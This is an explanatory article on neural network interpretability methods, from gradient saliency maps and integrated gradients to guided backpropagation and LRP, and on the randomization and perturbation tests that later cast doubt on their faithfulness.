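# Interpretability methods whose reliability was later doubted, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

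## What an explanation of a neural network claims and how it can be tested

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It is needed because engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, and no one knows in advance what those numbers mean. Since 2013 researchers have proposed a series of methods for making sense of them. Some produce a heat map over an image to show which pixels mattered for a decision. Others split a network's internal state into thousands of pieces and label each one. Several of the best-known methods spread widely before other researchers found tests that the methods failed, wholly or in part. How damaging such a failure is depends on what the method's proponents had claimed and what the test could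 detect.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by its own weight, adds up the results and a constant, and, in one common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

Suppose a tiny network scores the mood of a film review from two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the review contains the word "good" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "not". One layer of two neurons sits between input and output:

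h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

score = 2h₁ − 8h₂

The first neuron responds to "good". The second stays at zero unless both "not" and "good" are present. A review with only "good" scores 2, and a review with "not good" scores 2 − 4 = −2. A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for one input. In this example, the activation is (1, 0) for "good" and (1, 0.5) for "not good".

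A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training starts from random weights and uses gradients to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Many explanation methods instead use gradients with respect to the inputs. For the review "good", the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because a slight increase in x₂ leaves the second neuron below its threshold. But adding the whole word "not" lowers the score from 2 to −2, so the zero gradient doesn't mean that the word is irrelevant here.

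Language models do the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind current AI assistants, each layer adds its result to each token's list. An activation deep inside the model is therefore the starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person can name.

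### Crediting the input and reading the internals

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to compute attributions for text, including taking the gradient and deleting a word to see how the output changes.

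Deletion and gradients disagree even on the toy network. The review "not good" scores −2. Deleting "not" raises the score to 2, and deleting "good" raises it to 0, so deletion gives the two words scores of −4 and −2. Their gradients are −8 and −6. The deletion scores add up to −6, although the review scores only 2 points below an empty one. This mismatch arises because the two words act jointly, while a heat map has only one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify linearity as the assumption behind heat maps, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently of the rest.

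The other family breaks the model's internals into readable pieces. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and checking the description. For the toy network, the obvious parts are the two neurons. Large networks rarely divide into such clear parts, so researchers later turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a new set of parts. An attribution usually concerns one decision on one input, whereas a decomposition is supposed to show how the model handles a whole class of problems. The two families overlap, since researchers also compute attributions for internal components.

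Three tools recur in work on internals.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching means copying all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

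Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to change the model's behaviour. Researchers can find a direction for refusal, for example, by taking the model's average activations on requests it refuses and subtracting its average activations on requests it answers.

Patching between two prompts finds the components behind the difference in output but misses whatever the prompts share, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. In the toy network, copying the second neuron's value from the "not good" run into the "good" run flips the score from 2 to −2. Copying the first neuron's value does not change the score, because the value was 1 in both runs, even though the neuron affects the score in each.

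### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

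People cannot reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. For example, some image classifiers identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, one of several such shortcuts that Sharkey and colleagues list. A heat map that highlighted the fish would look right but hide this fault, while a faithful one would look wrong because it highlighted the fingers. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare an explanation with the words or pixels a person would have marked, since these tests reward agreement with human reasoning. They also argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

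An explanation can help its users without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

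Explanations of an ordinary trained network are hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare them with. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) explicitly acknowledges this for saliency maps. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers therefore assess the faithfulness of language model explanations through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that these proxies can give different results on different tasks and models.

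### Four kinds of test

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability methods produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. Researchers have tried to meet these criteria with randomized models, planted answers, interventions and baselines.

A randomization test checks whether an explanation changes when random values replace what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two forms in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first compares the saliency map from a trained network with the map from an untrained network of the same design. The second compares the original network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. If the maps hardly change, they cannot show what the model learned.

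The test can also be applied to language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently significant brain responses from the standard analysis. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained linear probes on BERT, an early transformer language model, to detect whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and could not statistically distinguish the real model from the copies at any layer. With probes for parts of speech, they could distinguish it only at the middle layers. Much of the information the probes detect is already in the words, and random layers preserve it.

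The result of such a comparison depends on which weights are randomized. In a further experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. This time they kept the model's learned token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the random layers, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the trained layers add, which randomizing everything would have mixed with the information already in the embeddings. Even so, an explanation that passes this test may depend on the learned weights and still describe them wrongly.

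When the correct explanation of a model is unknown, researchers can instead test a method on a model built to have a known one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that contain several objects and models trained to name only one of them, so the region a map should highlight is known. To test methods that explain a network's internals, researchers can compile a simple program into the network's weights and check whether a method recovers it. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark built on models that follow a known decision tree. Some of these models learned to give truthful explanations of their decisions, some to give false ones, and some to give none. These tests cover only answers that researchers can write down, so a method that recovers a decision tree may still fail on what a large model learns from ordinary text.

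Intervention means changing the input or the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Researchers can erase the words that a heat map ranks highest, switch off a neuron, patch an activation or steer along a direction. They test whether a component is necessary, so that removing it impairs the behaviour, and whether it is sufficient to preserve the behaviour when everything else is removed. Barez and colleagues recommend also running both tests on random components of the same size for comparison, since removing almost anything does some damage.

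Of the four, this comes closest to testing a causal claim, but several explanations can still fit the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network's input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If B is switched off, the output still matches the input, so A appears to be the whole mechanism. Switching off A instead makes B appear to be the whole mechanism. The two explanations are the same size, so a preference for the smallest one can't decide between them. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 can, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation based on B alone would not predict. The decisive experiment is easy to find in a network with two nodes, but in a large network with many redundant routes, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

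Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarize such experiments in a single number, even when they monitored the results as they came in or focused the evaluation on suspected failures. This makes it hard to know whether the number reflects a stable effect or chance variation in the sample. Asiaee proposes confidence intervals that remain valid under those conditions.

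Comparing a method with a baseline tests whether the method is useful, not whether its explanations are true. A baseline is a simpler or deliberately uninformed method that a new method must beat. Researchers compare the two on a downstream task, a practical job such as detecting harmful requests, where they can measure success without reference to interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison on real tasks, not chosen to favor the method, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and they found such comparisons uncommon. Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues still list missing baselines among the field's main evaluation problems. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, because if an auditor can obtain a model's secret just by asking it in the right way, extracting the same secret from the activations is little evidence that a tool is useful. *Pando*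 therefore credits a method only for what it adds to predictions made without access to the internals. Doing worse than a baseline does not prove an explanation false, just as the imaginary punctuation system's success did not prove its explanations true.

### Telling a dead end from a correction

A failed test alone is not enough to reject a method. Every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model does on some input, and a determined critic can find that input. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg criticized the field for routinely using counterexamples to refute methods. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. On that view, later research on a method is as informative as the failed test, and four questions help in interpreting it.

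When a method's reliability is doubted, some of its proponents defend the original claim, some narrow it, and some keep using the method while claiming less for it without saying so.

If the test that cast doubt on the method has become a standard check for new proposals, the field has gained a better way of catching errors, regardless of what happened to the method.

Later methods can reuse techniques from an earlier one. Researchers may still compute scores the same way after they stop making heat maps from them, or adapt a technique for reading activations so that it changes them.

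One of the four tests is whether the method still beats simple alternatives at some task. Its result is the hardest of the four to explain away, but it can change when someone tries a stronger baseline or a new task.

A method is not worth pursuing if all four answers are negative. Mixed answers are harder to interpret, because a claim can fail while the mathematics behind it becomes widely used, and a tool can remain useful for a practical task that has little to do with the explanation it was meant to provide.

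## Saliency maps and the randomization tests of 2018

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the saliency map for deep image classifiers, which ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for one class, such as "dog". Over the next few years, other researchers changed the calculation, mostly because the first maps were noisy and sometimes missed inputs that clearly mattered. The new maps looked better, and in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps also depended on what the network had learned.

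### From one gradient to six methods

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Deep networks aren't linear, but near any one image x a linear function approximates the class score S, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

map = ∂S/∂x

For colour images, each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. The map takes one pass of backpropagation, which calculates gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input. A bright spot marks a pixel where a slight change would move the score a lot.

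Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to find objects. They entered a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which entrants had to draw a box around the object in each image. Their network had learned only from labels, not object positions, and their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This is a respectable result for such a simple method, but it shows only that the maps tend to fall on objects.

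The gradient has a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no importance, even though the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

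One early variant multiplies the gradient by the input, entry by entry:

map = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The reasoning again comes from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is the amount it adds to the total. Adebayo and colleagues mention this product as a possible remedy for saturation, but it doesn't help in the example, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does help. It compares the input x with a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. (A baseline in this sense is a reference input, not a rival method.) It then averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance travelled:

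mapᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the line runs through the points 2α. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 after that. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The method's attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

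Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering images. One axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets some credit. Another requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. These axioms still leave room for choice. If a function returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A rival method from economics splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers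 later found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and it proves uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

Completeness also fixes only the sum of the attributions. For the review "not good" in the toy film-review network, with an empty review as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns −2 to "not" and 0 to "good". The sum is right, but "good" gets 0 only because its effects cancel along the line from the baseline to the review. It first raises the score, then lowers it once the second neuron switches on.

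SmoothGrad deals with noise. It adds random noise gᵢ to the image N times, computes some other map E for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

map = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ)

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses a deeper layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

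αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method relies on the ability of convolutional networks to locate objects even when trained only on image labels. The resulting map is coarse, since the last grid may be as small as 7 by 7.

The sharpest pictures came from guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*. It changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. If R is the gradient that arrives from the layer above, then

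passed back = R if R > 0 and the neuron is active, otherwise 0

Ordinary backpropagation applies only the second condition. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that the first condition excludes negative gradients because they lower the activation of the unit the researcher wants to visualize. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map to add fine detail.

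Dropping negative gradients loses information even in the toy network, whose score is 2h₁ − 8h₂. For "not good", the gradient is 2 at the first neuron and −8 at the second, so guided backpropagation discards the second gradient. The map gives 2 to "good" and 0 to "not". The review "good" gets the same map, although it scores 2 and "not good" scores −2.

### What Adebayo and colleagues randomized

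Adebayo and colleagues ran their test of the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random values, then those of the top two layers, and so on until every layer was random. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depended on. For the test of the labels, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of the training set.

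For ImageNet, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a standard classifier, in 17 stages. It also used a convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes. It shuffled labels only for these two smaller datasets.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using several measures of similarity. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The paper computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, which rank a pixel counting strongly against a class as high as one counting equally strongly for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The paper also correlated histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions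 of edges in different parts of an image. To calibrate the measures, it compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All the scores were within about 0.005 of zero, so a high score did indicate a real resemblance.

The researchers judged that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random and also when the labels were shuffled. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient also responded to the shuffled labels. The guided maps barely changed at any stage of the cascade. In a further comparison on X-rays from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the guided backpropagation map from a trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map of an entirely random one. With shuffled labels the guided maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit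 as evidence for the answer, so someone looking at them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

In the ImageNet cascade, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero for integrated gradients and gradient times input almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, just as it did for the plain gradient. But the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a bird in the photograph remained recognizable in the map after many layers had been randomized. Many heat maps display only the strength of the attributions, so they would show little difference.

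The choice of measure also affected the other verdicts. Measured by SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to their originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as a pass. A coarse, smooth map can score high on SSIM for reasons unrelated to the weights. Researchers later disputed how much passing or failing proves. Adebayo and colleagues had offered the tests as a step towards stricter evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

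One of their results needs correcting. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found and confirmed a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The claim that these maps are independent of the model's weights is therefore too strong. If the same code produced the bone-age comparison, that example is also suspect. The method still fails on later layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the guided backpropagation map did not change. This is a serious fault because the last layer determines which class the model predicts.

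### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

An explanation for this failure appeared the same year. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

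The proof works on one small patch of the image at a time. A random filter is active on a patch only if their dot product is positive, which means that the filter points at least roughly in the same direction as the patch. The average of all random filters is zero, but the average of the active ones is proportional to the patch. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each active filter by a later weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative contributions, so only positive multiples of the active filters remain, and their sum resembles the patch. Together, the sums for all the patches form an image that resembles the original photograph.

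Small filters matter here because the average over filters converges quickly when each filter covers only a few pixel values. For 3 by 3 colour filters, about a thousand are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues also tested a network whose neurons each took in the whole image. With 4,096 such neurons, the guided backpropagation map was noise. Even with 70,000 neurons and a shrunken image, the map was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

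Training changes the map mainly by removing parts of the photograph. The first-layer filters of a trained network respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more. The result is a clean outline with little background, much like what a person would draw to show which parts of the image the network had used. When Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 trained convolutional layers and random layers above them, the guided map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. The map therefore depends on early weights, which agrees with the correction by Sixt and colleagues.

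They also tested whether the maps distinguish between classes. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map, the noisier of the two, changed a great deal in response to the network's new decision, while the guided map hardly changed.

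Nie and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favorably, as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision rather than a score for each pixel. It also notes that the maps have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. On either account, they are a poor guide to why the network chose one class over another.

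Sixt and colleagues showed that the problem extends beyond guided backpropagation. They studied methods that pass a custom "relevance" score, instead of the gradient, down through the layers. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of each lower layer in turn. Several versions count only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices loses information about the starting relevance.

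An example with two neurons shows how a heat map can become almost independent of where the relevance starts. Suppose each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, as (1, 0), three layers turn it into (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). If it all starts on the second, the result is (13, 14). Since a heat map shows relative values, the maps for the two classes would look almost alike. With enough layers, the product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The top layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map.

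Sixt and colleagues tested a small network and two large ImageNet classifiers on 200 images, comparing each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that collapse in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a picture containing both a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT was the only one of these custom-score methods to pass their test. It measures changes from a reference input, as integrated gradients does, and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the layers. The plain gradient also keeps both signs and does not collapse. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues found.

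Sixt and colleagues suggest that this fault went largely unnoticed because researchers could always blame a strange map on the network, and because images in the standard datasets usually show one object, which leaves no second class for the map to get wrong. They add that the fault may do little harm in some applications. For example, local features can be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains no competing evidence.

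### How an image gets into its own explanation

Guided backpropagation recovers the image by discarding signs. Gradient times input and integrated gradients put the image into the map more directly, by multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a linear model, f(x) = w · x. Its gradient is w at every input, so its gradient and SmoothGrad maps are both w. Integrated gradients gives (x − x′) ⊙ w, where x′ is the baseline. With a black baseline, this is the image multiplied by the weights. (The paper prints half that amount, an arithmetic error that would violate completeness.) If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, while the integrated gradients map is a noisy version of the image.

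They confirmed the effect by multiplying the same image by two different random vectors. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when much of the image was zero. An MNIST digit is a white stroke on black, and black pixels are zero, so every product is zero outside the stroke. The map will therefore have the shape of the digit whatever the network does. Only the values within the stroke, and above all their signs, can carry information about the model, which is why the signed correlation collapsed in the cascade while the absolute one did not.

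This doesn't make the product wrong, since a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing to a linear model's score. But viewers are misled if they take the familiar outline as evidence that the network recognized the object.

Convolution alone can also produce a plausible outline. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. This pattern of activity, and therefore the gradient, is constant within a uniform area and changes at an edge. The map therefore traces edges even though the filter is untrained.

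That led them to compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. On ImageNet photographs, its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object the network has identified, so a person who already knows the answer can easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation of the network's output.

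### Shifted inputs and small perturbations

Two papers from late 2017 had already raised doubts by changing the input instead of the weights. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) started with a fully connected network that reads MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and output for every digit. They argued that a reliable method should therefore produce the same map for both networks.

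A single neuron illustrates the problem. With a weight of 2, no constant term and an input of 1, its output is 2, and gradient times input is also 2. If we subtract 1 from the input and add 2 to the constant term, the output and gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input falls to 0 because the input is now 0.

In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks because neither method multiplies by the shifted pixel values. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test even though it fails the randomization tests. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients passed if the baseline was a black image in each encoding and failed if it was a vector of zeros. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method whose maps it averaged.

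Kindermans and colleagues then designed a constant input shift to produce a misleading explanation. They drew a cat, calculated the shift that would make gradient times input reproduce the drawing for a chosen digit, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The predictions didn't change, but the explanation of the digit now contained a cat. Integrated gradients also failed, with either baseline.

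Integrated gradients has a fair defence. After the first shift, zero means white instead of black, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a white page and should give a different map. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, the map stays the same, even in the cat example. This defence requires someone to know how the data were prepared and to choose the baseline accordingly. Kindermans and colleagues worried about audio and text, where an absurd explanation is harder to spot than in an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, treats the sensitivity much as this defence does, as a result of reporting an attribution without stating the baseline. It also traces saturation and the failure of guided backpropagation on randomized networks to unstated choices.

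Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for small changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They limited how much any pixel could change and adjusted the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the original map and the new one. One version of the attack lowered the ranking of the pixels that had mattered most, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third shifted the attributions into a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

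They tested the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. As a comparison for their deliberate attacks, they raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random. For all three methods, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps stayed mostly intact, so this result discredits claims about individual pixels more than claims about regions. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more, though they affected integrated gradients the least.

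These attacks work because the network's function is curved. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so no change to the input can alter the map. In a curved function, a small change to the input changes the gradient, and an image has so many pixels that tiny coordinated changes to all of them add up. Maps for the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, were harder to attack, which is consistent with this explanation.

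Ghorbani and colleagues were careful to note that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The instability is in the network, so a faithful map has to reproduce it. Guided backpropagation failed differently, because its maps stayed the same when the decision changed. An unstable map is still hard to act on, even if it is faithful. A doctor who used the brightest region of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy could choose a different place after a change to the image too small to see, even though the diagnosis had stayed the same.

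## How saliency methods fared after the tests

The sanity checks of 2018 gave researchers a way to reject a saliency method, but others soon began to question the checks. The result of a randomization test depended on the images, the network and the measure of similarity, which weakened the case against some methods. Meanwhile, researchers developed a second argument against saliency methods that does not use randomized networks, and they began applying the gradient calculation behind the maps inside language models.

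### Objections to the randomization test

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that when a method produces similar maps for a trained and an untrained network, this is not always evidence against the method. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its image, so a map that highlights the digit is correct for a trained network. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. They suspect the same problem affects ImageNet, where photographs tend to show one centred object.

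In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks t that could have produced the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues had, in effect, considered only the natural task for each image.

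Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on parts of the image that an untrained one would not. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit. In the third, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a classifier to identify the one from a chosen group of five classes. On all three tasks, the trained network's maps differed visibly from the untrained network's, with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. For the espresso and baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso in the trained network's maps, while the untrained network's maps covered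 both photographs.

The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of the network. It also fits Nie and colleagues' explanation that the method reconstructs whatever parts of the image the filters let through. If training makes the filters stop responding to baboons, the baboon disappears from the map. The new tasks do not test whether the method can distinguish two classes within one trained network, which is where Nie and colleagues found it weakest.

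The test results also depend on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with a version that omits the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. When they randomized an image classifier from the top layer down, the maps without the multiplier soon looked like noise, while the full maps kept the outline of the image and scored about twice as high on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. On BERT, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, both versions changed as soon as the top layer was randomized. A token's embedding has no visual structure, and most of the multiplier's influence cancels when the attributions are summed over the embedding's several hundred numbers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare their maps with and without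 the multiplier.

Results on these tests can depend more on the network than on the saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested saliency methods on three networks that locate and label objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation did as well as integrated gradients on EfficientDet-D0 but much worse on Faster R-CNN. Part of the reason is that guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Randomizing Faster R-CNN also produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM scores for reasons unrelated to the object. The study used only 15 images, and much of the scoring was by eye.

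Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Binder and some of the co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. They noticed that randomization tests rank methods differently from tests that measure faithfulness to the model's output. One of the two reasons they gave is that random noise passes the randomization tests. A procedure that ignores the network and draws fresh random values every time produces two unrelated maps, which get the best possible score.

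The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so their activations do not change. Suppose one channel carries a value of 10 and another a value of 0.1, and random weights from the same normal distribution multiply both. The first channel still contributes more than the second over 99 per cent of the time. A faithful map of the partly randomized network should therefore partly resemble the original map, but the test penalizes that resemblance.

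In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over many samples to reduce noise in the result. The other randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps with each other. It assumes that a network that has learned nothing should give a more disordered map. Both versions gave more reliable results in their experiments, but a map can pass either one and still be wrong about the trained network.

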